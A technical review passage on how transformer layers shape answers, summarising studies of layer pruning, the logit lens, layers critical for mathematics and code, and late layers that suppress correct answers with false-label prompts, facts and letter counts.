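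Successful steering doesn't show that an unaltered model uses the same direction to choose. To test whether it does, Shih and colleagues measured how far each prompt's vector extended along the direction, then swapped these values between matching confident and doubtful prompts at eight layers. The combined effect of the two swaps was 68% of the original difference in copying in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, and almost nothing for random directions. The total would have been 200% if each swap had completely reversed the effect of the wording, so even in Qwen each swap moved the answers only about a third of the way on average. The models seem to use the direction, but it accounts for only part of their choice.

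### When one answer pulls ahead

Fouilhé and colleagues measured the gap in 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, averaging it over 500 prompts about capitals in each condition. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Dotsinski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the scores of both answers hardly changed in the first 15 of the 32 layers.

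Truncation and the logit lens give the same next-token scores, so a model with the top half of its layers removed would show no clear average preference between the two cities. The two cities' scores could still have separated earlier on individual prompts. If "London" led by 4 on half the prompts and "Warsaw" led by 4 on the other half, the average gap would be zero.

Whether a model chooses the recalled answer or the one in the prompt can depend heavily on the wording. Qwen3-14B chose the recalled capital 0% of the time with the question-and-answer prompt about Poland, 71% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" instead of the question, and 95% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The false statement was the same each time. In the GPT-2 models, the largest difference among five wordings was only 7 to 16 points.

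Other small changes to the prompt also had large effects:

- Stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model choose it at least 85% of the time.
- Adding about 128 tokens on plant cells before the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of copied answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the share by up to 39 points in the Ministral models.
- Changing the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London" lowered the share from 51% to 9% in the largest Pythia model, but left it at about 97% in the smallest.

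The smallest model therefore seems to repeat the city regardless of what the sentence means. Results vary so much with the wording that a single wording is a poor basis for judging whether a model, with or without layers removed, relies more on the prompt or on its weights.

### What happens before the gap opens

The late separation is good evidence that the choice between the two answers becomes clear at the last position only in later layers. It doesn't show that the model computes either answer late, because "London" is in the prompt from the start and the vector at "Poland" may hold information about Warsaw well before the last position does.

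Some of the conflict between the prompt and the stored fact can also occur at the subject's position. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested models that accept both text and images. When they stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement in the early layers, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they repeated the test with the feed-forward outputs at the subject replaced by those from a run without the block. Early attention to the false statement therefore seems to weaken recall at the subject itself, many layers before a lens at the last position would show a preference.

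These models need more layers to identify a subject from a picture than from its name. When the prompt gave a false location for a building, Gemma 3 12B answered with the real country 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the pictured building too late for the false statement to suppress recall. To test this, they took the picture's vectors from later layers of a run without the false statement and inserted them at the first layer, so that the building was already identified from the start. In the three models they tested, the share of stored answers fell to near the level for named subjects.

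The difference between names and pictures was small in Gemma 3 27B, and the experiments on the other models used the kinds of question where it was largest. Still, those experiments show that early layers can determine which answer is strongest in late ones. Removing late layers can't reveal this, because it leaves the early suppression in place.

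## Skipping layers inside the stack: multiple choice, trivia, mathematics and code

Skipping a layer inside the stack tests whether a model needs that layer, because the layers above it stay in place and still produce the answer. Truncation can't test this, because it always removes the top of the stack. Some models can lose nearly half their layers and still answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, while others can no longer do school mathematics after losing a single layer. Most of this variation comes from the task, and some from how researchers score the answers.

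### Choosing a block to remove

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers that barely change the residual stream. If a block's output is almost the same as its input, the layers above it will receive nearly what they expect once the block has gone. For each block of n layers, they compared the vectors at the last token of a text before and after the block:

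distance = (1/π) · arccos( h_l · h_(l+n) / (|h_l| |h_(l+n)|) )

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A block that turned (10, 0) into (10, 1) would have a distance of about 0.03. Gromov and colleagues averaged this distance over many passages of web text and removed the block with the smallest average. In a step they call "healing", they then retrained the model briefly, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the removed block.

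They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. In general, the blocks that changed the vector least were deep in the stack, but blocks that included the last layer changed it about as much as any. The method therefore removes mostly deep layers and keeps the last one.

A block can be important even if its angle is small. If "Warsaw" is only slightly ahead of "Poland", a small turn can reverse their order. A layer that mattered only for arithmetic could also look dispensable on web text, which contains few calculations.

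### A flat score, then a collapse

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat and then dropped to chance. The drop came after the Llama 2 models had lost 45–55% of their layers, Mistral 7B 35%, Phi-2 25% and the first-generation Qwen models 20%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, followed the same pattern. Healing improved these scores only modestly.

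Healing made a much bigger difference to next-token loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Without healing, the loss rose steeply at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily through that point, and in Llama 2 70B it was still rising slowly with 80% of the layers gone. A model can predict web text almost as well as before and still score at about chance on MMLU, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them require picking the right option from a list.

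Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, Llama 2 70B's MMLU score soon fell close to chance, but with healing this method worked nearly as well as choosing the block by similarity. Llama 3.1 8B, however, kept its MMLU score without its last 14 layers and without retraining. The two experiments differ in both the model and the layers removed. In the Llama 2 experiment, the last layer remained and received a vector from much lower in the stack, which may have caused damage that removing the last layer too would avoid.

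Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, tried to explain why the collapse is so sudden. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the right option's average lead over its closest rival, which they call the decision margin.

The margin was negative in the lower layers and turned positive at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Up to about layer 13, Llama 3 8B favoured the same option on almost every question. Its choices then began to vary before the margin turned positive.

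Shi and colleagues next removed layers one at a time, always choosing the one that changed the vectors least. The first layers they removed were above the turning point, and removing them did little harm. Once they began removing layers below it, the margin stayed negative all the way to the output and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3-4B, which has few layers above its turning point, collapsed soonest. Across models and tasks, the correlation between the turning point and the share of layers that could be removed was −0.96. This figure depends heavily on the difference between Qwen and the other models, because there were only three models and two had turning points at nearly the same depth.

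Many of the upper layers were already gone when the removals reached the lower ones, so the collapse could be due to how many layers were missing instead of which ones. A comparison with truncation suggests that the choice of layers matters too. After Shi and colleagues removed 13 layers from Llama 3 8B, retraining could not restore a positive margin, whereas the closely related Llama 3.1 8B still did well on MMLU without its last 14. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tests.

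### Deleting or swapping one layer

Removing a single layer shows in more detail where a model is vulnerable. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers, without retraining. When the altered layers were away from the ends of the stack, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions on ordinary text. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so some neighbouring layers seem to work in either order.

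Deleting the first layer left every model unable to favour any particular token. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding, translating each token into the format that the rest of the model uses. Altering the last layers also did damage, though less consistently. Swapping the final two ruined the predictions of some models but not those of the GPT-2 models.

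From these results and further measurements on models from five families, they propose that computation goes through four stages:

| Stage | Approximate depth | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Combine pieces of words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to the middle | Work out meanings in context | A simple classifier can best tell the senses of a word such as "bank" apart in the middle layers |
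| Prediction ensembling | From the middle on | Turn those meanings into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way up |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

In one test of the last two stages, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model made the model's predictions more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen an existing prediction. But much of the other evidence comes from counting neurons or reading vectors without changing the model. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

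The averages also come from ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. A middle layer that can be removed with little effect on such text can still be essential for a particular task.

### Layers that mathematics needs

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found that the mathematical accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B depends heavily on a few layers. They skipped one layer at a time and had the model write out solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). Removing layer 23 of Qwen's 28, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama's 32, lowered accuracy by as much as 60–80%. On TriviaQA, removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 10–30%, and no layer stood out, although removing the earliest layers stopped both models from writing coherent text.

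The tests were repeated on versions of each model trained to follow instructions, to imitate a stronger reasoning model, or to solve problems through reinforcement learning. The same layers were critical in nearly all of them, and at every level of difficulty in MATH500. The additional training apparently improved the models' mathematics without changing which layers it depended on.

The critical layers don't all depend on the same parts. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, removing either attention or the feed-forward part lowered accuracy, and removing both lowered it more. In Llama's layer 18, almost all the loss came from removing the feed-forward part. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* reports that removing all the attention in the middle third of the hybrid Falcon model's layers cut its GSM8K score from 40% to zero.

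Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B is especially sensitive to the removal of layer 6, 23 or 35, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 50 percentage points or more. They traced the effect of layer 35 to a few attention heads, which they call "reasoning heads". But layer 35 is the model's last layer, so no later layer can attend to its output, and its output at each position can only affect the choice of the next token. The heads could be essential for an operation simpler than reasoning, such as copying a number from the problem into the solution. That would fit the evidence that the base version of this model uses attention near the top of the stack to copy names.

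The contrast with trivia is also complicated by how much the model must get right in each task. A trivia answer can be a single name, and Nepal and colleagues accepted any response that contained it, while a mathematics answer requires a series of correct steps. Trivia accuracy may hold up because the model can recall a fact through several paths, or because a short answer gives the damaged model fewer chances to go wrong.

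Song and colleagues compared extraction and recall more directly, using OpenBookQA with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. When they removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was higher with the evidence and usually fell less. The evidence helped most when the missing layer was in the middle or upper part of the stack. This agrees with the experiments that removed late feed-forward parts, although the evidence also makes the questions easier.

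### Code and summaries

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) extended the single-layer tests to programming and summarisation, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions. Scores on XSUM, a test of summarising news articles, barely changed unless removing the layer made the model's writing repetitive or incoherent.

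Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to match brackets in its code, for example opening with "[" and closing with ")". Qwen also needs this layer for mathematics, so "mathematical reasoning" may be too narrow a name for what the layer does. Arithmetic and bracket matching both require one exact token that depends on several earlier ones, whereas a summary can usually be worded in many ways.

They then removed a quarter of each model's layers and retrained the shortened model on responses the intact model had written. The table gives the share of the intact model's score that remained when they chose which layers to remove by similarity. The multiple-choice column averages MMLU and the six benchmarks from the truncation experiments. MBPP+ is a second programming test, in which the model starts from a description in words.

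| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

Multiple choice held up much better than mathematics and code in every model, but summarisation did not always hold up. Mistral lost almost all of its XSUM score. Llama's XSUM score depended on which layers were removed. After losing two layers from the end of the stack and being retrained, Llama kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. When the two layers removed were those that changed the vectors least, it kept 98% of its XSUM score.

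Shrestha and colleagues don't explain this collapse, but removing the layers may have damaged the model's ability to stop rather than its ability to summarise. They observed that without layer 24, Mistral gave valid responses and then kept rambling. A summary followed by a page of unrelated text would score badly, but a checker could still find the right number in a rambling solution to a mathematics problem.

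### What retraining restores

Retraining can help show whether a model has lost an ability or still has it but can't express it. Without its last eight layers, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its multiple-choice performance after retraining on about 90,000 of its own responses. That seems far too little data to teach the model most of the facts those benchmarks require. More likely, the remaining layers still had access to many of the facts, and retraining helped the model turn them into probabilities for the next token.

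Mathematics recovered much less. In their most favourable test, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems, using solutions written by the intact model:

| Model | Intact | Best score after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Without this training, Qwen had scored 2.1% and Llama 0.9%. Errors in the training solutions can't explain the gap in these two models, because 94% of Qwen's and 86% of Llama's were correct. Only 43% of Mistral's were correct, which may have lowered its score.

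More general training data did not close the gap either. With ten times as many responses, Qwen kept 54% of its GSM8K score instead of 33%, but its performance on MBPP+ and XSUM fell, so the average over the four writing tasks hardly changed. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers, was the most heavily retrained model tested, and it still struggled with simple sums after 94 billion tokens of additional training. Its developers report stronger results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions, so the lost ability may be recoverable, but with much more training than multiple choice requires.

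### Choosing an answer and writing one

These tests differ in how they are scored as well as in subject. Song and colleagues found that removing middle and late layers hurt performance on MMLU much more when the model had to write its answer than when it only had to choose one. When a model writes its answer, each mistake also becomes part of the text it continues from.

Mathematics also looks robust if the model only has to choose from given answers. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, removing any one layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by at most 6 to 8 points. On GSM8K, where the same model had to write out its solutions, some removals lowered accuracy by 60 points. The two tests use different problems, so scoring may not be the only reason for the gap.

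Shrestha and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by giving Qwen2.5-7B arithmetic problems with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They scored the model on whether the right digit was its top prediction and, separately, on whether it gave the right answer when writing freely.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Next token only | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| A quarter of the layers removed | 37% | 22% |
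| After retraining | 74% | 59% |

Writing was harder by 15 or 16 points at every stage. Removing layers therefore damaged the arithmetic itself, and the demands of writing explain almost none of the fall on these sums. A similar test with brackets gave the same kind of result. When the model only had to supply one missing closing bracket, accuracy fell from 85% to 40%, and retraining raised it only to 49.5%.

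Most of the retrained model's additional failures on GSM8K, however, come from faulty reasoning rather than arithmetic slips. Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the errors in 100 wrong solutions from the intact model and 100 from the retrained one. Faulty reasoning alone accounted for 67 of the first set and 66 of the second, while arithmetic alone rose from 14 to 23. The paper emphasises the rise in arithmetic errors, but the intact model fails about 11% of GSM8K problems and the retrained one about 71%, so the same share represents far more errors in the retrained model. For every 100 problems, errors of reasoning alone rose from about 7 to 47, while errors of arithmetic alone grew proportionally faster, from about 1.5 to 16.

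### One early error

An example from Nepal and colleagues shows how a small arithmetic error can ruin a solution. Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 15, the Llama base model correctly set up the time for one page as 20/8 minutes, but gave the result as 4 instead of 2.5. It then correctly multiplied 120 by 4 to get 480 minutes. Converting this correctly to hours would have given 8 instead of 5, but the model made another mistake and answered 96.

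Small error rates compound over a long solution, as they do when a model recites a long passage. If removing a layer lowered accuracy on each step from 99% to 95%, and errors were independent, accuracy would fall by 4 percentage points on a one-step question but from 82% to 36% on a 20-step solution. Models can correct their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect unless removing the layer also weakens that ability.

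Removing even a few layers can apparently make longer reasoning less useful. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models trained to reason at length before answering, and allowed them between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The intact models did better with more tokens, but Qwen3-8B gained little from them after losing two or three layers. In s1.1-7B, losing even one layer greatly reduced the benefit. On one problem, that model found the right candidate and then rechecked the same invalid cases over and over. On another, it repeated a single sentence about divisibility by 17. Retraining on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit.

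The hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME24 dropped to near zero once 10% of its layers were removed, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. Small differences on a 30-problem test mean little, but this drop was large.

In an earlier experiment, Gromov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy still stayed flat until they had removed many layers. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any. They concluded that deep layers matter for reasoning and that writing many tokens doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to losing layers, which the MMLU result seems to support.

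The MMLU test is weak evidence for the second claim. The intact model scored about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning and 69% when it didn't, so the reasoning probably didn't produce the right answers, and errors in it may have had little effect. HellaSwag scores can fall early even though the test is multiple choice and the model writes nothing, because they depend on the probabilities of whole sentences.

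### Do deeper layers compute anything new?

If mathematics depends on combining intermediate results, a deeper model might be better at it because it has room for more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models really do something different with the extra layers. They took two models trained separately, Qwen2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5 14B with 48, and looked for a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one:

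error = |h_large − M h_small| / |h_large|

Here M is a matrix fitted for that pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded roughly to the middle of the other. If the large model had used its additional layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good match in the small one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

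The test could miss new computation that makes up only a small part of the vector. An intermediate result might account for 1% of a vector's length and still determine the answer, but failing to predict it would hardly raise the error. The evidence is stronger for the overall organisation of the two models than for any particular calculation.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that larger models use about the same share of their layers as smaller ones. It also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and found no significant increase in the depth the trained versions used. This agrees with the finding that such training does not change which layers are critical for mathematics.

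Csordás and colleagues also replaced the vector of one token at a time with an uninformative average and recorded the last layer at which this still changed the answer. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, every part of the problem mattered until about the middle of the stack and hardly at all afterwards. The later steps of the calculation didn't use later layers than the earlier steps. Llama's critical layers, 15 and 18, are close to that midpoint, but Qwen2.5-7B's layer 23 is much nearer the top, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the second half of a model only refines a prediction.

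Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics problems learned to use more depth for later steps, but a pretrained Llama model mostly did not, even after further training on such problems. This may be less necessary in large models, because they can write out intermediate results. Each written result goes back into the model as a token and passes through the whole stack again, so a long calculation can reuse the same few layers at every step. That would explain how a model can use no more depth for hard problems than for easy ones and still fail at both when one of those layers is removed.

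## When late layers overturn a correct answer

Removing late layers usually makes a model worse, but on some prompts it improves the answer. When the examples in a prompt have false labels, some models classify text more accurately if researchers stop them partway through their layers. Other studies report that late layers lower the scores of correct facts and counts. Some researchers conclude that the model represents the correct answer internally but doesn't output it. The evidence for this is mixed, and the same layers help on many other prompts.

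### Examples with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. The 14 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. The labels in a prompt were either correct or consistently wrong. In a toy dataset, for example, tomato, garlic and kale are all labelled "sport", and the model has to label "beet". With 40 examples, GPT-J, which has 28 layers, was 28 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones.

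Measured with the logit lens, GPT-J's accuracy in the lower layers was about the same with either kind of label. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and accuracy with false labels then declined. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking". On all but one dataset, GPT-J did better with the layers after 16 removed than with all its layers. Llama 2 7B did better with the layers after 19 removed on all 14 datasets.

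They then removed only the attention or only the feed-forward parts of the late layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX):

| Model | Labels | Complete | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | False | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J | True | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | False | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
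| GPT-2 XL | True | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | False | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | True | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing late attention helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late feed-forward parts hardly helped. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals made a clear difference with false labels, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even without its late layers, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate with false labels than with true ones, which means that much of the loss of accuracy had already occurred by layer 16.

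Halawi and colleagues traced part of the remaining damage to late heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They used only the toy dataset to pick the five GPT-J heads that did this most, about 1% of the total. Zeroing these heads' outputs narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were true. Removing every layer after layer 16 narrows the average gap by about 42%, so the five heads may account for most of the effect of removing those layers. But when only half of the labels were false, removing the five heads narrowed the gap by just 15%.

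Whether the complete model's answers are wrong is debatable. After 40 examples that call every positive review "negative", a reader could reasonably infer that the labels have swapped meanings. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing the sentiment labels with "A" and "B", and found that the lower layers then did no better than chance. Those layers therefore depend on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative", but the test doesn't establish that they detect false examples or that the late layers' use of the new meanings is an error. Random labels provide better evidence of error because they have no new meaning to learn. They also made late layers less accurate than earlier ones, although they lowered GPT-J's accuracy by only 15 points overall instead of 28.

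### Correct facts in the last layer

Late layers can copy wrong answers from false examples, but they can also make a correct answer less likely when the prompt contains no misleading text. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer lowered the probability of the right answer in all five models they tested (three sizes of GPT-2, OPT 1.3B and Llama 2 7B). This happened for both countries' capitals and the makers of products, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

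Most heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small attend to the first position of the prompt whatever the question, and this adds the common tokens that dilute the answer. When Lv and colleagues made these heads attend only to the current position, the capital's probability after the attention part rose from 13.4% to 31.7%. The feed-forward part still reduced it to 15.5%, by pushing the vector towards a frequency-weighted average of the whole vocabulary. Much of that push is the same for every prompt, and subtracting this constant undid most of the feed-forward part's reduction. Lv and colleagues describe their account of the feed-forward part as "anecdotal", because they could check it only in GPT-2.

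A fall in the correct answer's probability changes the model's output only if another word overtakes it. If "Paris" drops from 40% to 20% and no other word exceeds 10%, the model still outputs "Paris". A word that does overtake it may also be a good continuation. After "The capital of France is", GPT-2 small tends to choose safe words such as "not". When the prompt was "France's capital is", "located" was already the lens's top word at layer 9 of 12 in almost every case, so the last layer had no correct top prediction to overturn.

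### Counting letters

A count has only one right answer, so no other number is an equally good continuation. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%, and the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

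Even so, the models' vectors contained information about the count. Datta and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a vector, and tested them on new words. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B they did worse at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information seems not to reach that token.

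They then took about 100 prompts that each model got wrong and used the logit lens to follow this gap:

gap at l = P_l(the model's final answer) − P_l(the right answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, attention added another 9 and the feed-forward part 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late increase came from the feed-forward part of the last layer, which added 7.5 points.

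The gap can widen even when the right answer gains probability, so a widening gap isn't enough to show what Datta and colleagues call suppression of the right answer. Suppose "1" rises from 2% to 40% and the right answer, "2", rises from 1% to 25%. The gap then grows from 1 to 15 percentage points. It must also be positive at the final layer, because the analysis includes only prompts the model got wrong.

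The study copied activity from a normal prompt into one with a different word or letter, and found an attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that made the right answer less likely. The paper places this head in the last layer but numbers that layer 32, whereas the model has 36 layers. Because the study did not disable the late parts, it can't show that the models would have counted correctly without them.

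### What happens when the late part is removed

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) disabled late parts of two models on the related task of counting how often "apple" appears in a list. When "apple" appeared ten times, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The lens showed a late feed-forward part introducing each wrong number, in layer 14 of 16 in the smaller model and layer 26 of 28 in the larger one. The table shows the models' answers for lists of different lengths, with that part's output set to zero or replaced with its average over lists of ten different words.

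| Repetitions of "apple" | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, intact | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Removing the part from the smaller model never corrected a wrong answer, and it made the one right answer wrong. In the larger model, replacing the part's output with an average brought the answer close to the right count, but replacing it with zero did not. This is good evidence that the part contributes to the larger model's error. In the smaller model, the part changes which wrong answer the model gives.

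Venkatesh concludes that the late part overwrites a correct count, because a probe could recover the count almost perfectly from the layers below. But when the lens was applied just before the part that writes the wrong answer, the top number in the smaller model was 12 for every list tested, from 7 to 15 words. In the larger model it was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it was right for ten words only by coincidence. The probe may also have been detecting the prompt's length rather than a count, since each extra "apple" adds one token.

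A probe may also find a count that plays no part in the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a probe could read a count at every depth of six models. Editing that signal at the last token did not change the answer, but replacing the entire last-layer vector with one from another prompt did.

The late layers of the larger Llama model aren't always harmful. With the original list, they increased the wrong answer's lead over the right one by 1.75. When commas separated the words, the same layers reduced that lead by 4.13, and the model counted correctly.

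### Why lowering a right answer can pay off

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of real text, which is often something other than the fact a researcher has in mind. Suppose that "The capital of France is" continues with "the" 75% of the time and with "Paris" 25% of the time. The average loss is

−0.25 · ln P("Paris") − 0.75 · ln P("the")

If a prompt is followed by "Paris" 25% of the time and "the" 75% of the time, a model that gives "Paris" 90% and "the" 10% has an average loss of 1.75 nats. If its last layer lowers "Paris" to 25% and raises "the" to 75%, the loss falls to 0.56. The layer improves the prediction by the standard used in training, even though it makes the only factual answer less likely.

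The same reasoning applies when a model is unsure of the fact. This loss heavily penalizes a confident mistake, and falling back on common words reduces the penalty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the less confident a model is, the closer its predictions tend to be to the overall frequencies of tokens. It also identified neurons in the last layer that help cause this. These findings fit Lv and colleagues' account of the last layer, and the stage in which late layers weaken unlikely candidates.

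Lowering a word's score can also prevent needless repetition. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the prompt. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps make "war" the top prediction. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this operation, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text remained.

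Earlier studies had described the head as working against the right answer, because they tested it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer there is "Mary", which repeats an earlier word. Other heads copy the name, and this one lowers the name's score because it has been copied. On ordinary text, however, the head reduces the model's loss. In the prompts about capitals, Lv and colleagues found that this head and another in layer 11 mainly lower the score of the country's name, which makes the model less likely to write that the capital of France is France.

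### How a suppressing head develops

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced a similar head through the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same kind of sentence. Early in training, all three did worse than chance at choosing between the two names. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in only 32% of cases, even though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

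At that point, some heads were already copying the repeated name, "John". When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of these heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the preference for "John" weakened. The head that lowers "John" in the finished model was hardly active yet. Its attention to the second "John" was less than 1% at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training.

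They next transplanted only this head's final weights into the early model. Accuracy in the smallest model rose from 32% to 69%, and across the three models the transplant closed 35 to 68% of the difference in logits between the early and finished versions. The head isn't solely responsible for the improvement, since the finished models still chose correctly 78 to 99% of the time without it.

In these models suppression helps the right answer, because the copied name is the wrong one. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first, but they suggest that suppression may only become useful once there is a copied word to suppress. The heads they found are not especially late (the one in the 410-million-parameter model is in layer 12 of 24), so the study explains how one kind of suppression arises but not why the last layer suppresses correct facts or counts.

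### Did the model know the answer?

Picking the most accurate layer after seeing the results makes early stopping look better than it would be in practice. GPT-J's gain with false labels is too large for this to explain, and it came from a single layer used on every dataset. GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance or to the choice of layer.

Counting a question as known whenever the right answer ranks first at any layer can overstate what a model knows. A model that guessed at random, independently at each of five layers, would get a four-option question right at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75^5). The guesses at real layers are not independent, but as they change from layer to layer, one can still be right by chance.

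The scoring in the experiments with false labels was also lenient. To correct for bias towards particular words, Halawi and colleagues compared each label's probability with its own median over the dataset. If "positive" usually gets 2% but gets 3% on a positive review, that counts as correct even if "negative" gets 5%. This is a sensible way to detect information about the right label, but a model stopped at the layer being scored might not output that label.

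Late reversals may also account for only a minority of errors. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that, in a model that processes sound, most wrong answers appeared at about the same depth as correct answers normally do, and later layers never revised them. Stopping the model early would not have recovered a better answer in those cases.

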